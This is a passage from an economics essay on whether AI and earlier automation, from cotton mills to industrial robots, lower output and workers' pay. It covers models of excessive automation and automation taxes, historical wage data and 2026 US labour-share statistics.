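Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms. A worker can do a task for a wage *w*, or AI can do it at a cost *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and *k* measures how fast this integration cost rises. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. New jobs or transfers replace a share *η* of what displaced workers lose. Each automated task then lowers the industry's sales by

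*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

All firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on automating until the integration cost of the next task uses up the rest of the saving:

share each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

share that maximises joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which widens as the number of firms grows.

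In one illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and 30% of a displaced worker's lost income is replaced. If the wage is 100, automating a task saves the firm 70 before integration costs. The displaced worker's income also falls by 70, so the industry loses 35 in sales. A firm with very many competitors bears almost none of that loss, so it automates every task that costs less than 70 to integrate. The firms would do best jointly if they automated only the tasks that cost less than 35 to integrate, so they automate twice as much as is best for them.

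The table assumes that the hardest task would cost 100 to integrate, as in the paper's charts. The changes are averages over all tasks, relative to no automation.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in sales | Change in profit | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −12.3 | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| 2 | 53% | −18.4 | +4.6 | −36.8 |
| 7 | 65% | −22.8 | +1.6 | −45.5 |
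| Very many | 70% | −24.5 | 0 | −49.0 |

A single firm bears all the lost sales itself, so its choice maximizes joint profit. With very many firms, lost sales and integration costs use up the entire saving. Owners are then no better off than without AI, while workers have lost nearly half their income.

Foreseeing the lost spending does not stop firms from automating, because other firms' automation lowers a firm's sales without changing what that firm gains by automating one more task itself.

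Owners can even lose money if AI saves little. Suppose AI costs 80, integration is free and there are two firms. Automating a task saves 20 but costs the industry 35 in sales, split equally between the firms. A firm that automates alone gains 2.50 per task, and its rival loses 17.50. If both automate, each loses 15 per task, yet each still does better by automating, whether or not the other does.

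### Why a tax per task works in the model

With seven firms, each task that one firm automates costs the other six 30 in lost sales. A tax of 30 per automated task makes the firm pay for this loss, and it then automates 35% of tasks instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would raise displaced workers' incomes and allow a lower tax later. To collect the tax, the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid it.

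They find that other policies help less:

- A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates another task, so it does not change the firm's choice.
- A tax on profits takes the same fraction of them whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same.
- Sharing profits with workers returns some of the lost spending. But even if all seven firms gave workers their entire profit, they would still automate 61% of tasks.
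- Better retraining narrows the gap. If it doubled the share of lost income that workers recover to 60%, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17.
- A voluntary agreement would break down, because each member would gain by leaving it.

In the model, displaced workers recover a fixed share of income, but that share may fall as more firms automate. Takuma Kimura has extended the model to allow for this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports Kimura's point that the best tax may be the same whether the share falls because displaced workers compete for the same vacancies or because each firm's automation has eroded its own workers' skills.

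### Whether output falls

In the basic model, lost spending by displaced workers does not reduce total output. AI and people produce the same amount per task, so firms keep selling the same quantity, and the price drops until customers buy all of it. Other customers buy the goods that displaced workers can no longer afford, and pay less for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the fall in profits and wages a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody, but their total leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. They acknowledge this omission when they discuss more productive AI, but it affects the basic model too.

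Net output can still fall because displaced workers move to less productive work, as in the case of worker rents. Suppose AI uses up resources worth 30 for each task, and the displaced worker finds a job that produces 30. The new output only offsets the resources AI uses, so net output falls by the integration cost. The model assumes this loss of earning power rather than deriving it from weak demand.

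In one extension, AI produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates even more to take customers from its rivals, but the rivals do the same and no firm gains market share. This widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them, although physical output rises. In another extension, wages fall as firms automate, which makes workers cheaper to keep. In a numerical example, seven firms automate 44% of tasks when 26% would be best.

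Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They concede that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this test.

### When owners spend or invest their gains

The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. If they spent half their income there, as workers do, the saving of 70 would bring back the 35 in lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, with seven firms, this would lower the automated share only from 65% to 61%, still far above 35%. But the remaining gap comes entirely from integration costs, which the model treats as money that nobody receives. In reality, firms would pay that money to engineers and suppliers, who would spend some of it.

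In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects more broadly to a similar argument in a popular essay by Citrini Research. He argues that every dollar of output is someone's income. Owners either consume that income or save it, and their saving finances investment. Falling prices also lead people to buy more, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres are themselves demand.

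The data centres are better evidence than the accounting identity that output equals income, which holds in a slump as well as in a boom. If owners try to save more than firms want to invest, firms cannot sell everything they make, and output and income fall until saving matches investment.

The economist Alex Imas describes an extreme case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for themselves and ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over all the work, the workers have no income, and the owners buy only 200 items a day, though the machines could produce 10,000. This outcome requires that something stop the workers from fishing for one another, perhaps the owners' control of the shore and the trees.

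Imas also gives a numerical example in which workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, cheaper goods raise people's basic consumption only from 38 to 40, and nobody invests. Output falls from 100 to about 52.

If basic consumption were 40, output would fall as soon as labour's share dropped below about 57%. These numbers therefore do not support one of Imas's reasons for thinking a fall in output unlikely, which is that labour's share would have to collapse. A better reason is that investment could rise to offset the lost consumption. At the same spending rates, if labour's share fell from 60% to 57%, investment would have to rise by only about 2% of output. If labour's share fell to 5%, investment would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% of output.

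*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that concentrated share ownership limits how much AI profits add to consumption. Other sources of demand offset most of what the exposed workers lose, but modest changes in the assumptions reverse the sign of the overall effect. Output, consumption and capital rise in the paper's scenario with strong productivity growth.

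### What the central bank can do

Whether investment fills the gap depends partly on interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study this in a model of the economy. Workers spend everything they earn, so their wages return to firms as sales. Owners' income returns to firms only if owners consume or invest it. At a fixed real interest rate, the total amount owners want to consume and invest does not change, so their income cannot grow. If output starts at 100 and owners' share rises from 40% to 43%, output has to fall to about 93, so that their income is 40 again.

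The table shows the long-run results with their parameters, under which automation could raise output by 10%. They call this calibration highly speculative. Owners' income is measured before depreciation.

| | Before | After, real interest rate fixed | After, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Wage bill | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |
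| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Average real wage (before = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104.5 |

In the middle column, owners earn the same as before while output and total wages fall, as in Ricardo's £20,000 example. Output falls here because firms lack customers, whereas in Ricardo's example it falls because the owner lacks the means to pay workers. The average wage among those still employed rises slightly, because the loss falls on the 13% who are out of work.

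If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom instead of a slump. To do this, the bank must at first tolerate some inflation, because real wages have to fall to keep people in work and employers rarely cut pay in money terms. Later, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero, and the bank may be unable to cut that far. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' spending. A tax on automation could also limit the loss of spending, but it would give up part of the 10% gain.

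### When a whole region loses customers

A central bank cannot set a separate interest rate for one city. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) reply directly to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas with a model of a region whose service firms buy AI from elsewhere. A firm can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or replace them with AI. The team's pay is a fixed cost, but the firm can charge more for the team's work, so a smaller share of each sale goes to AI. Keeping a team is therefore worthwhile only if sales are high enough.

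The following numbers are invented to fit this structure. A team costs 100 a year and spends half its pay on local services. Customers from outside the region spend 220 per firm, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. Sales per firm are therefore 270 if every firm keeps its team and 220 if none does. AI costs a firm 20% of its sales if it keeps its team and 60% if it automates.

| Profit of one firm | If it keeps a team | If it automates |
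|---|---|---|
| All others keep teams | 116 | 108 |
| All others automate | 76 | 88 |

No firm wants to be the only one to automate or the only one to rebuild its team, so the outcome can depend on what firms expect others to do. If more than 60% of firms had teams, the rest would gain by rebuilding theirs. A temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams could therefore be enough to restore teams, whereas the tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model must last as long as displaced workers lose income.

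Here local output falls. The wages and profits that the region's firms generate drop from 216 to 88 per firm, while quality-adjusted prices stay the same. But unlike in Ricardo's case, owners lose too, and part of the region's loss is income for the AI supplier, which the model leaves out, so national output need not fall. Local ownership does not solve the problem, and Banerjee and Wang find that it can widen the range of conditions in which both outcomes are possible, because payments for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms.

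### Servants, luxuries and machines

Ricardo thought there "could not fail to be a demand" for whatever useful product displaced capital was used to make, because people's desire for comforts and ornaments has no limit. But he still thought workers should care what owners buy.

Ricardo thought that spending on servants creates more jobs than spending on furniture, because producing the servants' food and clothing takes about as many people as making furniture of the same value, and the servants are employed too. He applied the same reasoning to war. A tax that pays for soldiers creates jobs that disappear when peace returns and taxpayers go back to buying wine and furniture. The discharged soldiers then compete for work and push wages down.

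In modern terms, the demand for labour depends on how much of the owners' spending becomes wages. If they pay servants £100, all of it does. If they spend £100 on goods made with a labour share of 60%, about £60 does, and less does if they buy machines made mostly by other machines.

Furniture and machines both provide work for the people who make them, but a machine, unlike furniture, may then do work that people are paid for. Owners who spend their gains on machines that take over new tasks can therefore prevent a shortage of demand and still leave workers with less.

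## What earlier machinery and robots did to output and pay

British manufacturers of the early nineteenth century spent much of their profit on more machinery. Cotton was the boom industry, yet most of its workers became poorer. Historians have tried to work out from rough national figures whether the whole country lost as well. Industrial robots spread from the 1990s, and economists can study their effects by comparing towns, countries and firms, but each comparison leaves out part of the effect on the economy as a whole.

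### Cotton workers from 1780 to 1820

To make cotton cloth, people first spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn. Acemoglu and Johnson report that in the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. Larger mules cut it to 1,000 hours by about 1790, and mules with powered assistance to 300 by about 1795.

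People still wove by hand, mostly at home, so cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. The trade was easy to learn and cost little to enter. In its golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Machines had taken over spinning and raised the demand for labour in the next task, weaving, which is an example of the productivity effect in task-based models.

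Then weavers' pay collapsed. The table uses the figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collected, in old pence (d), 240 to the pound. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Weekly pay of a factory worker | 121d | 124d |
| Average weekly pay in cotton | 201d | 108d |
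| Total weekly pay in cotton | £229,000 | £164,000 |

Prices rose over these years, so weavers' real wages more than halved. The industry employed a third more people in 1820 than in 1806, but its real wage bill was more than a third smaller. Cotton's share of British output grew from 4–5% in 1805–1807 to 7–8% in 1811–1813. So in this one industry, output rose while the average wage and the wage bill fell. This resembles Ricardo's example of the farmer with the horses, except that employment in cotton increased.

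Much of the collapse in weavers' wages between 1800 and 1820 seems to have happened before the power loom, a weaving machine for factories, was common. The power loom is still the usual explanation, and the Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) gives it. Average pay in cotton had already dropped to 150d by 1815, and that drop was more than half of the total fall. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the first power looms were hardly faster than a person, so they cannot have displaced many weavers.

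A likelier cause of the early fall is that so many people took up weaving. In 1806 weavers earned twice as much as factory workers, but almost anyone could learn to weave, so that advantage was unlikely to last. Competition from the power loom became much more serious in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver working at home.

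Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that weavers' high pay in the golden age also helped bring the power loom into use, by making it profitable to develop looms that would otherwise have been too inefficient to sell. In modern terms, these looms were so-so automation.

Weavers responded to lower pay by working more. Historians believe they worked 14–16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. Samuelson's defence of Ricardo requires people to withdraw their labour when wages fall, but these weavers were too poor to do so. Most also had no other work to move to, because factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to absorb the rest. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline and preferred to work at home for lower pay.

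### The women who had spun by hand

Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, disputes the view of many economists of the time that spinning proved machinery does no lasting harm, because displaced spinners could become weavers. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and many fitted spinning around seasonal farm work. Cotton weaving employed 240,000 people at its peak, so it cannot have absorbed most of the spinners. In 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

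There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used what travellers and parishes wrote about the work available to women. Of 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. He also compared places that appear both in this survey and in descriptions from around 1770. Only one of them had little or irregular work for women then, but by the 1830s half did, and hand spinning had disappeared from all of them.

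This is good evidence of a lasting loss of work, but spinning machines were not the only cause. Threshing machines were also taking away winter jobs on farms, and the population was growing quickly. The loss would not appear in average wage figures, because they leave out the women who stopped earning anything.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. In *Engels’ pause* (2009), Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. He estimates that labour's share of income fell from about 60% to about half, and that the return on capital rose from near 10% to over 20%.

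In Allen's explanation, new technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners invested part of these profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to keep pace with output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. This is the race between automation and capital accumulation that Korinek and Suh describe. Workers gained because owners invested, whereas the owner in Ricardo's example consumes his whole income.

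Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of British output. He found that Allen's 46% should have been 39%. The table gives his results next to Allen's labour shares, with output per worker and the real wage set at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Average real wage | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen) |
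|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 57% | 55% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 60% | 44% |

Wages still lag behind output per worker for decades in these figures, but by less than Allen thought. Crafts's labour share rises between 1800 and 1840 even though wages grow more slowly than output, because the two columns use different prices. The real wage depends on the prices of what workers bought, much of which was food. The labour share compares their pay with the value of everything Britain made, including cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. A week's wages therefore bought a growing quantity of British products but not much more of what workers consumed. The formula that links output, the labour share and the wage bill works only if the same prices are used throughout.

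The dispute also depends on estimates of national income. Allen avoided price indices by dividing money wages by money income, and with an older income estimate he still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. A large fall now looks doubtful. Crafts's income estimates are newer, and his labour shares are closer to those of other historians. Allen himself later used contemporary tables of incomes by social class and, according to Crafts, found a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

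Economic historians disagree about wages as well. Gregory Clark estimates that the average real wage rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen and Crafts prefer the lower estimates, and so do Acemoglu and Johnson, who find that wages across the economy were largely flat until at least the 1820s.

Total output grew over this period, and none of these disagreements is about whether it fell. In Crafts's figures, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1770 to 1800 and by 1.6% a year from 1800 to 1830. Output per worker fell by about 2% between 1810 and 1820, but if the number of workers grew at its average rate for the period, total output still rose by about a tenth. Even if the average real wage did not rise between 1800 and 1830, as Allen estimates, the national wage bill grew because the number of workers rose by almost half.

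Machinery's contribution to the slow growth of wages is harder to determine. Crafts calculates that Britain's population growth, which was much faster than before, would alone have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820 if population had still affected pay as it had earlier. Wages instead rose slightly, so machinery may have prevented a fall. Wars, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain also kept food expensive.

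National figures are also a weak test of what machinery did, because so little of the economy used it. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

### Robots in American local labour markets

An industrial robot needs no operator and can be programmed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied what happened to American workers as robots spread between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets.

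Firms may install robots where business is already changing for other reasons, so simply comparing places with many and few robots would be misleading. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead measured how exposed each zone was to robots. They combined the spread of robots through 19 industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States with the share of each zone's workers in those industries before robots became common. A zone that made cars, for example, counted as highly exposed whether or not its own firms later installed robots.

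In a zone with one more robot per thousand workers, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and average wages fell by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that depended on local workers' spending. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment shrank to 0.25 points but the effect on wages grew to 1.1%.

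Places exposed to robots had done no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, which is evidence against the main worry, that they were declining anyway. The results hold without Detroit, the most exposed zone, and after adjusting for imports from China. Other kinds of equipment did not reduce employment or wages in the same way, which supports the idea that the harm comes from displacing workers and not from investment in general.

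### Why a local estimate is not a national one

The comparison measures how much worse an exposed zone did than other zones, so it misses anything that affects all zones equally. As an example, the table gives invented changes in the number of jobs for two towns with 1,000 workers each, only one of which gets a robot.

| What happens elsewhere | Town with the robot | Other town | Difference between towns | Both towns together |
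|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Cheaper goods create a few jobs | −4 | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| Cheaper goods create as many jobs as the robot destroys | −3 | +3 | −6 | 0 |
| The other town loses customers too | −7 | −1 | −6 | −8 |

The comparison gives six jobs per robot in every row, while the true total ranges from no loss to a loss of eight. Choosing between the rows requires a theory of how the towns affect each other.

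Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model in which robots make goods cheaper for the whole country and people elsewhere receive part of the profit. In this model, adding one robot per thousand workers lowers the national share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowers wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs by 2020. The local figures come fairly directly from the data, but the national ones also depend on the model.

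Neither set of figures measures total output, but the national one allows a rough calculation. If workers are paid what they add to output, the loss of 3.3 jobs per robot lowers output by 3.3 people's pay every year. The robot makes up for this only if it saves at least as much. In later work on worker rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot saves about 30% of the cost of the labour it replaces. To save that much, each robot would have to do the work of 11 people.

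If a robot does the work of three people, it saves 0.9 times a worker's pay and leaves the economy worse off by 2.4 times a worker's pay. With one robot per thousand workers and a labour share of 60%, total output would be about 0.14% lower. So the American estimates are compatible with a fall in output caused, as Samuelson described, by people leaving work as wages drop. The calculation is too rough to show that this happened. A robot that works several shifts may replace far more than three people, and some of the capital may have come from extra saving, in which case the return on that capital also adds to output.

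*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) summarises research by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, who found that robots also reduced employment and wages in German manufacturing. The job losses were smaller than in the United States, and growth in other local industries made up for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear gain in any other industry in the United States. Robots can evidently reduce total local employment in one country and change only its composition in another.

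### Robots across countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of growth, they used the fact that some industries were likely to adopt robots sooner because their tasks suited robots better. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which raised productivity by about 5% over the whole period. Total factor productivity also rose, and the prices of the industries' products fell.

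Labour productivity can rise without output rising, as Ricardo's example shows, so the number of hours worked matters just as much. An earlier version of *Robots at Work* reports that robots had no significant effect on total hours, although it found some signs of fewer hours for low- and middle-skilled workers. If hours really did not change, total output must have risen. The same version found that robots raised wages.

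The most direct evidence that robots increased output has become less convincing. Florian Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots have so far given productivity a small boost at best. He also found strong signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results, which makes the average published estimate too high. A small boost matters for Ricardo's question because it leaves less to offset any loss of employment.

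Reviews of the effects on workers also find averages close to zero. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found no significant effect on wages overall, though studies of the United States tended towards negative results. *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) found little overall effect on wages or employment, but harm in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

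These averages are less informative than they look, because they combine estimates of different things. A study of firms may find that robots create jobs while a study of towns finds that they destroy them. Both may be right, but their average does not estimate the effect on the whole country.

### Firms that install robots and their competitors

The Dutch data in *Robots and Workers* show why studies of firms and studies of towns can reach opposite results. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen followed about 47,000 industrial firms from 2009 to 2020 and found only 218 that imported robots, but these were large and employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample. Compared with similar firms, they increased output by 14.9% and hours worked by 4.3%, while labour's share of their income fell by 4.6 percentage points.

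The wage bill at these firms did not shrink, even though labour's share of output fell. If that share started at 60%, it fell to 55.4% while output grew by 14.9%, so total wages rose by about 6% and the owners' income rose by 28%.

Firms whose competitors adopted robots did worse. When robot adoption among a firm's competitors was one standard deviation higher, the firm's output was 4.4% lower and its hours worked were 6% lower. The average worker at a firm without robots was exposed to a bit less than a third of that much adoption by competitors. If the effect is proportional, hours at these firms fell by nearly 2%. Because these firms employed most of the workers, they lost about five times as many hours as the robot users gained. This estimate is very rough, and it leaves out jobs that cheaper industrial goods may have created elsewhere in the economy.

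American factories show a similar division. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that between 2010 and 2022 employment at plants that adopted robots rose by 15% relative to plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. But the comparison plants were losing workers because of the robots, so total employment could have fallen despite the relative gain. For example, if two plants start with 100 workers each, and one grows to 105 while the other shrinks to 91, the first has 15% more workers than the second, but the two together have lost four.

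The comparison is also difficult because firms that are already successful are more likely to buy robots. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen adjusted for firms' earlier size and productivity, and followed individual workers. When they compared different workers, robots appeared to lower wages by 5.4% for people in jobs that robots can do and raise them by 3.4% for everyone else. When they looked at changes in the same person's pay, the effects shrank to a loss of 1% and a gain of 1.5%. Much of the apparent effect came from the kinds of people these firms employed, some of whom had worked there before the robots arrived.

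### Whether a fall in output could have gone unnoticed

The evidence that machines caused losses to particular groups is strong and comes from several countries and two very different technologies. The groups that lost were usually those whose tasks the machines took over. There is also good evidence that robots lower labour's share of income in the firms and industries that use them, but no comparable evidence that automation has ever reduced a country's total output.

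The absence of evidence for a large fall in output is good evidence that there wasn't one. If machinery had halved British output, as in Ricardo's example, or even reduced it by a tenth, the fall would still be visible under any plausible revision of the historical estimates. A large fall caused by robots would also be visible, since robots spread through economies with far better statistics.

A small fall would be much harder to detect, because nobody can observe the same country without the machines and output usually grows for other reasons. If a new technology lowered output by 1% over a decade in which population growth and other inventions raised it by 15%, the national accounts would still show growth of about 14%. The 0.14% loss in the rough calculation for American robots is less than one month's growth in an economy that grows by 2% a year. Comparisons between towns or industries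 cannot show whether national output fell either, because they miss effects on the whole country.

Economists therefore have to use models to estimate the national effect. Past automation raises output in both Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of worker rents and Asriyan and colleagues' model of junior careers, but it would lower output if the machines saved less than assumed.

The small scale of past automation also limits what we can learn from it. Between 1993 and 2007, firms added only one robot per thousand workers in the United States and 1.6 in western Europe. Even if each robot had caused a large loss, the total would have been small.

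## What AI investment has done to output, pay and jobs so far

Companies are spending far more on AI than they did on robots. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Using the midpoint of each range, these three companies alone planned to spend about $505 billion, or 1.5% of American GDP, though some of it was for warehouses or for data centres abroad. Spending on this scale could affect national output and pay in ways that the smaller spending on robots could not.

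### Output has grown while total pay has stood still

The best single source for the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP. All the figures in the table come from the August 2026 release, because combining releases would confuse economic changes with data revisions. The real wage bill (hours worked multiplied by real hourly pay), the last row and the earlier labour shares are calculated from the bureau's indexes.

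| Second quarter of 2025 = 100, except the labour share | Q2 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 97.6 | 100 | 101.7 | 102.0 | 102.5 |
| Hours worked | 99.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.3 |
| Real hourly pay | 98.4 | 100 | 101.1 | 100.7 | 99.9 |
| Real wage bill | 98.2 | 100 | 101.1 | 100.9 | 100.2 |
| Labour share | 54.6% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 52.9% |
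| Real income other than pay | 98.3 | 100 | 103.4 | 105.3 | 107.7 |

Pay includes benefits and an estimate for the self-employed. The bureau adjusts pay for inflation with the consumer price index, and the last row uses the same index. That row includes depreciation and some taxes as well as profit, interest and rent, so it is broader than Ricardo's net produce.

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.5% and the real wage bill by only 0.2%, so workers received almost none of the growth. Over the last two quarters of that year, the wage bill fell by 0.9% while output rose by 0.8%. People worked slightly more hours, so the whole fall came from lower real pay per hour.

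Hourly pay grew in money terms at an annual rate of 2.7% in the second quarter, but consumer prices rose at a rate of about 6%, so real pay fell.

The change in the real wage bill depends on the price index used, as it did for Britain's industrial revolution. The prices of what businesses produce rose by 4.9% over the year, compared with 3.8% for consumer prices. The wage bill therefore rose by 0.2% when adjusted for consumer prices but fell by 0.9% when adjusted for business prices. Consumer prices are the better guide to workers' living standards, while the labour share depends on business prices.

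These output figures do not subtract depreciation, and computer chips lose their value quickly, but net output almost certainly grew too. Depreciation is roughly a sixth of American GDP, so it would have had to grow by about 15% in a year to cancel a 2.5% rise in gross output. If data centres and their equipment lasted five years on average, $505 billion of them would add about $100 billion, or 2%, to annual depreciation.

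Figures for the third quarter are less complete. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9% before inflation. Quarterly figures vary widely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of productivity growth is often wrong by a percentage point or more. Growth over the whole year, reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is steadier.

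### The record low in the labour share

The bureau later revised the labour share for the second quarter from 52.9% to 52.8%, the lowest since its records began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The first-quarter figure was also a record low when first published, at 54.1% according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. It was about 53.7% in the August data, so revisions alone can move the share by nearly half a point.

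The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. It equals unit labour costs divided by business prices, so it falls when unit labour costs fall, unless prices fall at least as fast.

Employees' share of gross domestic income, a different measure, also fell to a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article predicts that 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including government, and leaves out the self-employed, so we cannot compare its level with the bureau's 52.8%.

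Profits have grown much faster than pay. In the first quarter of 2026, the profits of companies outside finance were about 11% higher than a year earlier, while their total pay was 4% higher, both before adjusting for inflation. These figures are calculated from the bureau's August tables. The profit figure is after depreciation, so it is closer to net produce than the last row of the table. International Business Times reports that corporate profits had reached a record share of the economy by the third quarter.

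### How much of the fall is due to AI

The US labour share began to fall long before AI was common at work. In a November 2026 speech on AI and inequality, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

On the bureau's August data, the share had already fallen to about 54.8% by early 2024, when few firms used AI much, so at least seven-tenths of the fall from the post-war range to 52.8% had happened by then. Economists blame the fall on earlier automation, the growth of very profitable firms with few employees, and the movement of factory work abroad. Part of the fall may not be real. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall up to then to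 the way statisticians estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay.

The more recent fall needs a separate explanation, since the share hardly changed between mid-2024 and mid-2025 and then fell nearly two points in a year. If AI had caused this by replacing workers, we would expect output per hour to rise quickly while pay lagged behind. That pattern fits the third quarter of 2025 fairly well, when productivity grew at a rate of 5.2%, but not the first half of 2026, when most of the fall took place.

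Over those two quarters, output per hour rose by only 0.5%, hourly pay by 1.2% and business prices by 3.0%. The labour share fell by about 1.3 points, mainly because prices rose faster than pay. It would have fallen by about 1 point even if productivity had not grown. A burst of inflation can cause such a fall without any new technology, and pay often catches up later.

AI could still be partly responsible. Chips and memory have been scarce, so the companies that sell them can charge far more than it costs to make them. The resulting profits raise owners' share of income even if no worker loses a job to AI. This effect would come from the investment boom and could disappear once supply catches up.

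Barr worried about a more permanent shift, in which income will continue moving from workers to owners if a few AI companies keep most of the gains. Competition could instead make AI cheap enough for small businesses to benefit. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Barr as finding "relatively little displacement" so far, along with some evidence that AI was adding jobs.

Faster productivity growth also has more than one possible cause. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) noted in August that businesses had been producing more with roughly the same labour for several quarters, and listed AI and better use of existing staff as possible reasons. In an earlier report, it described a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022. Firms that had hired too many people could increase output for a while without hiring more, even without AI.

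Productivity growth since the end of 2019 has been normal by historical standards. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947.

### Whether data centres have displaced other production

If AI investment were having the same effect as building the machine in Ricardo's example, Americans would be consuming less, or building fewer houses and factories, while data centres were being built.

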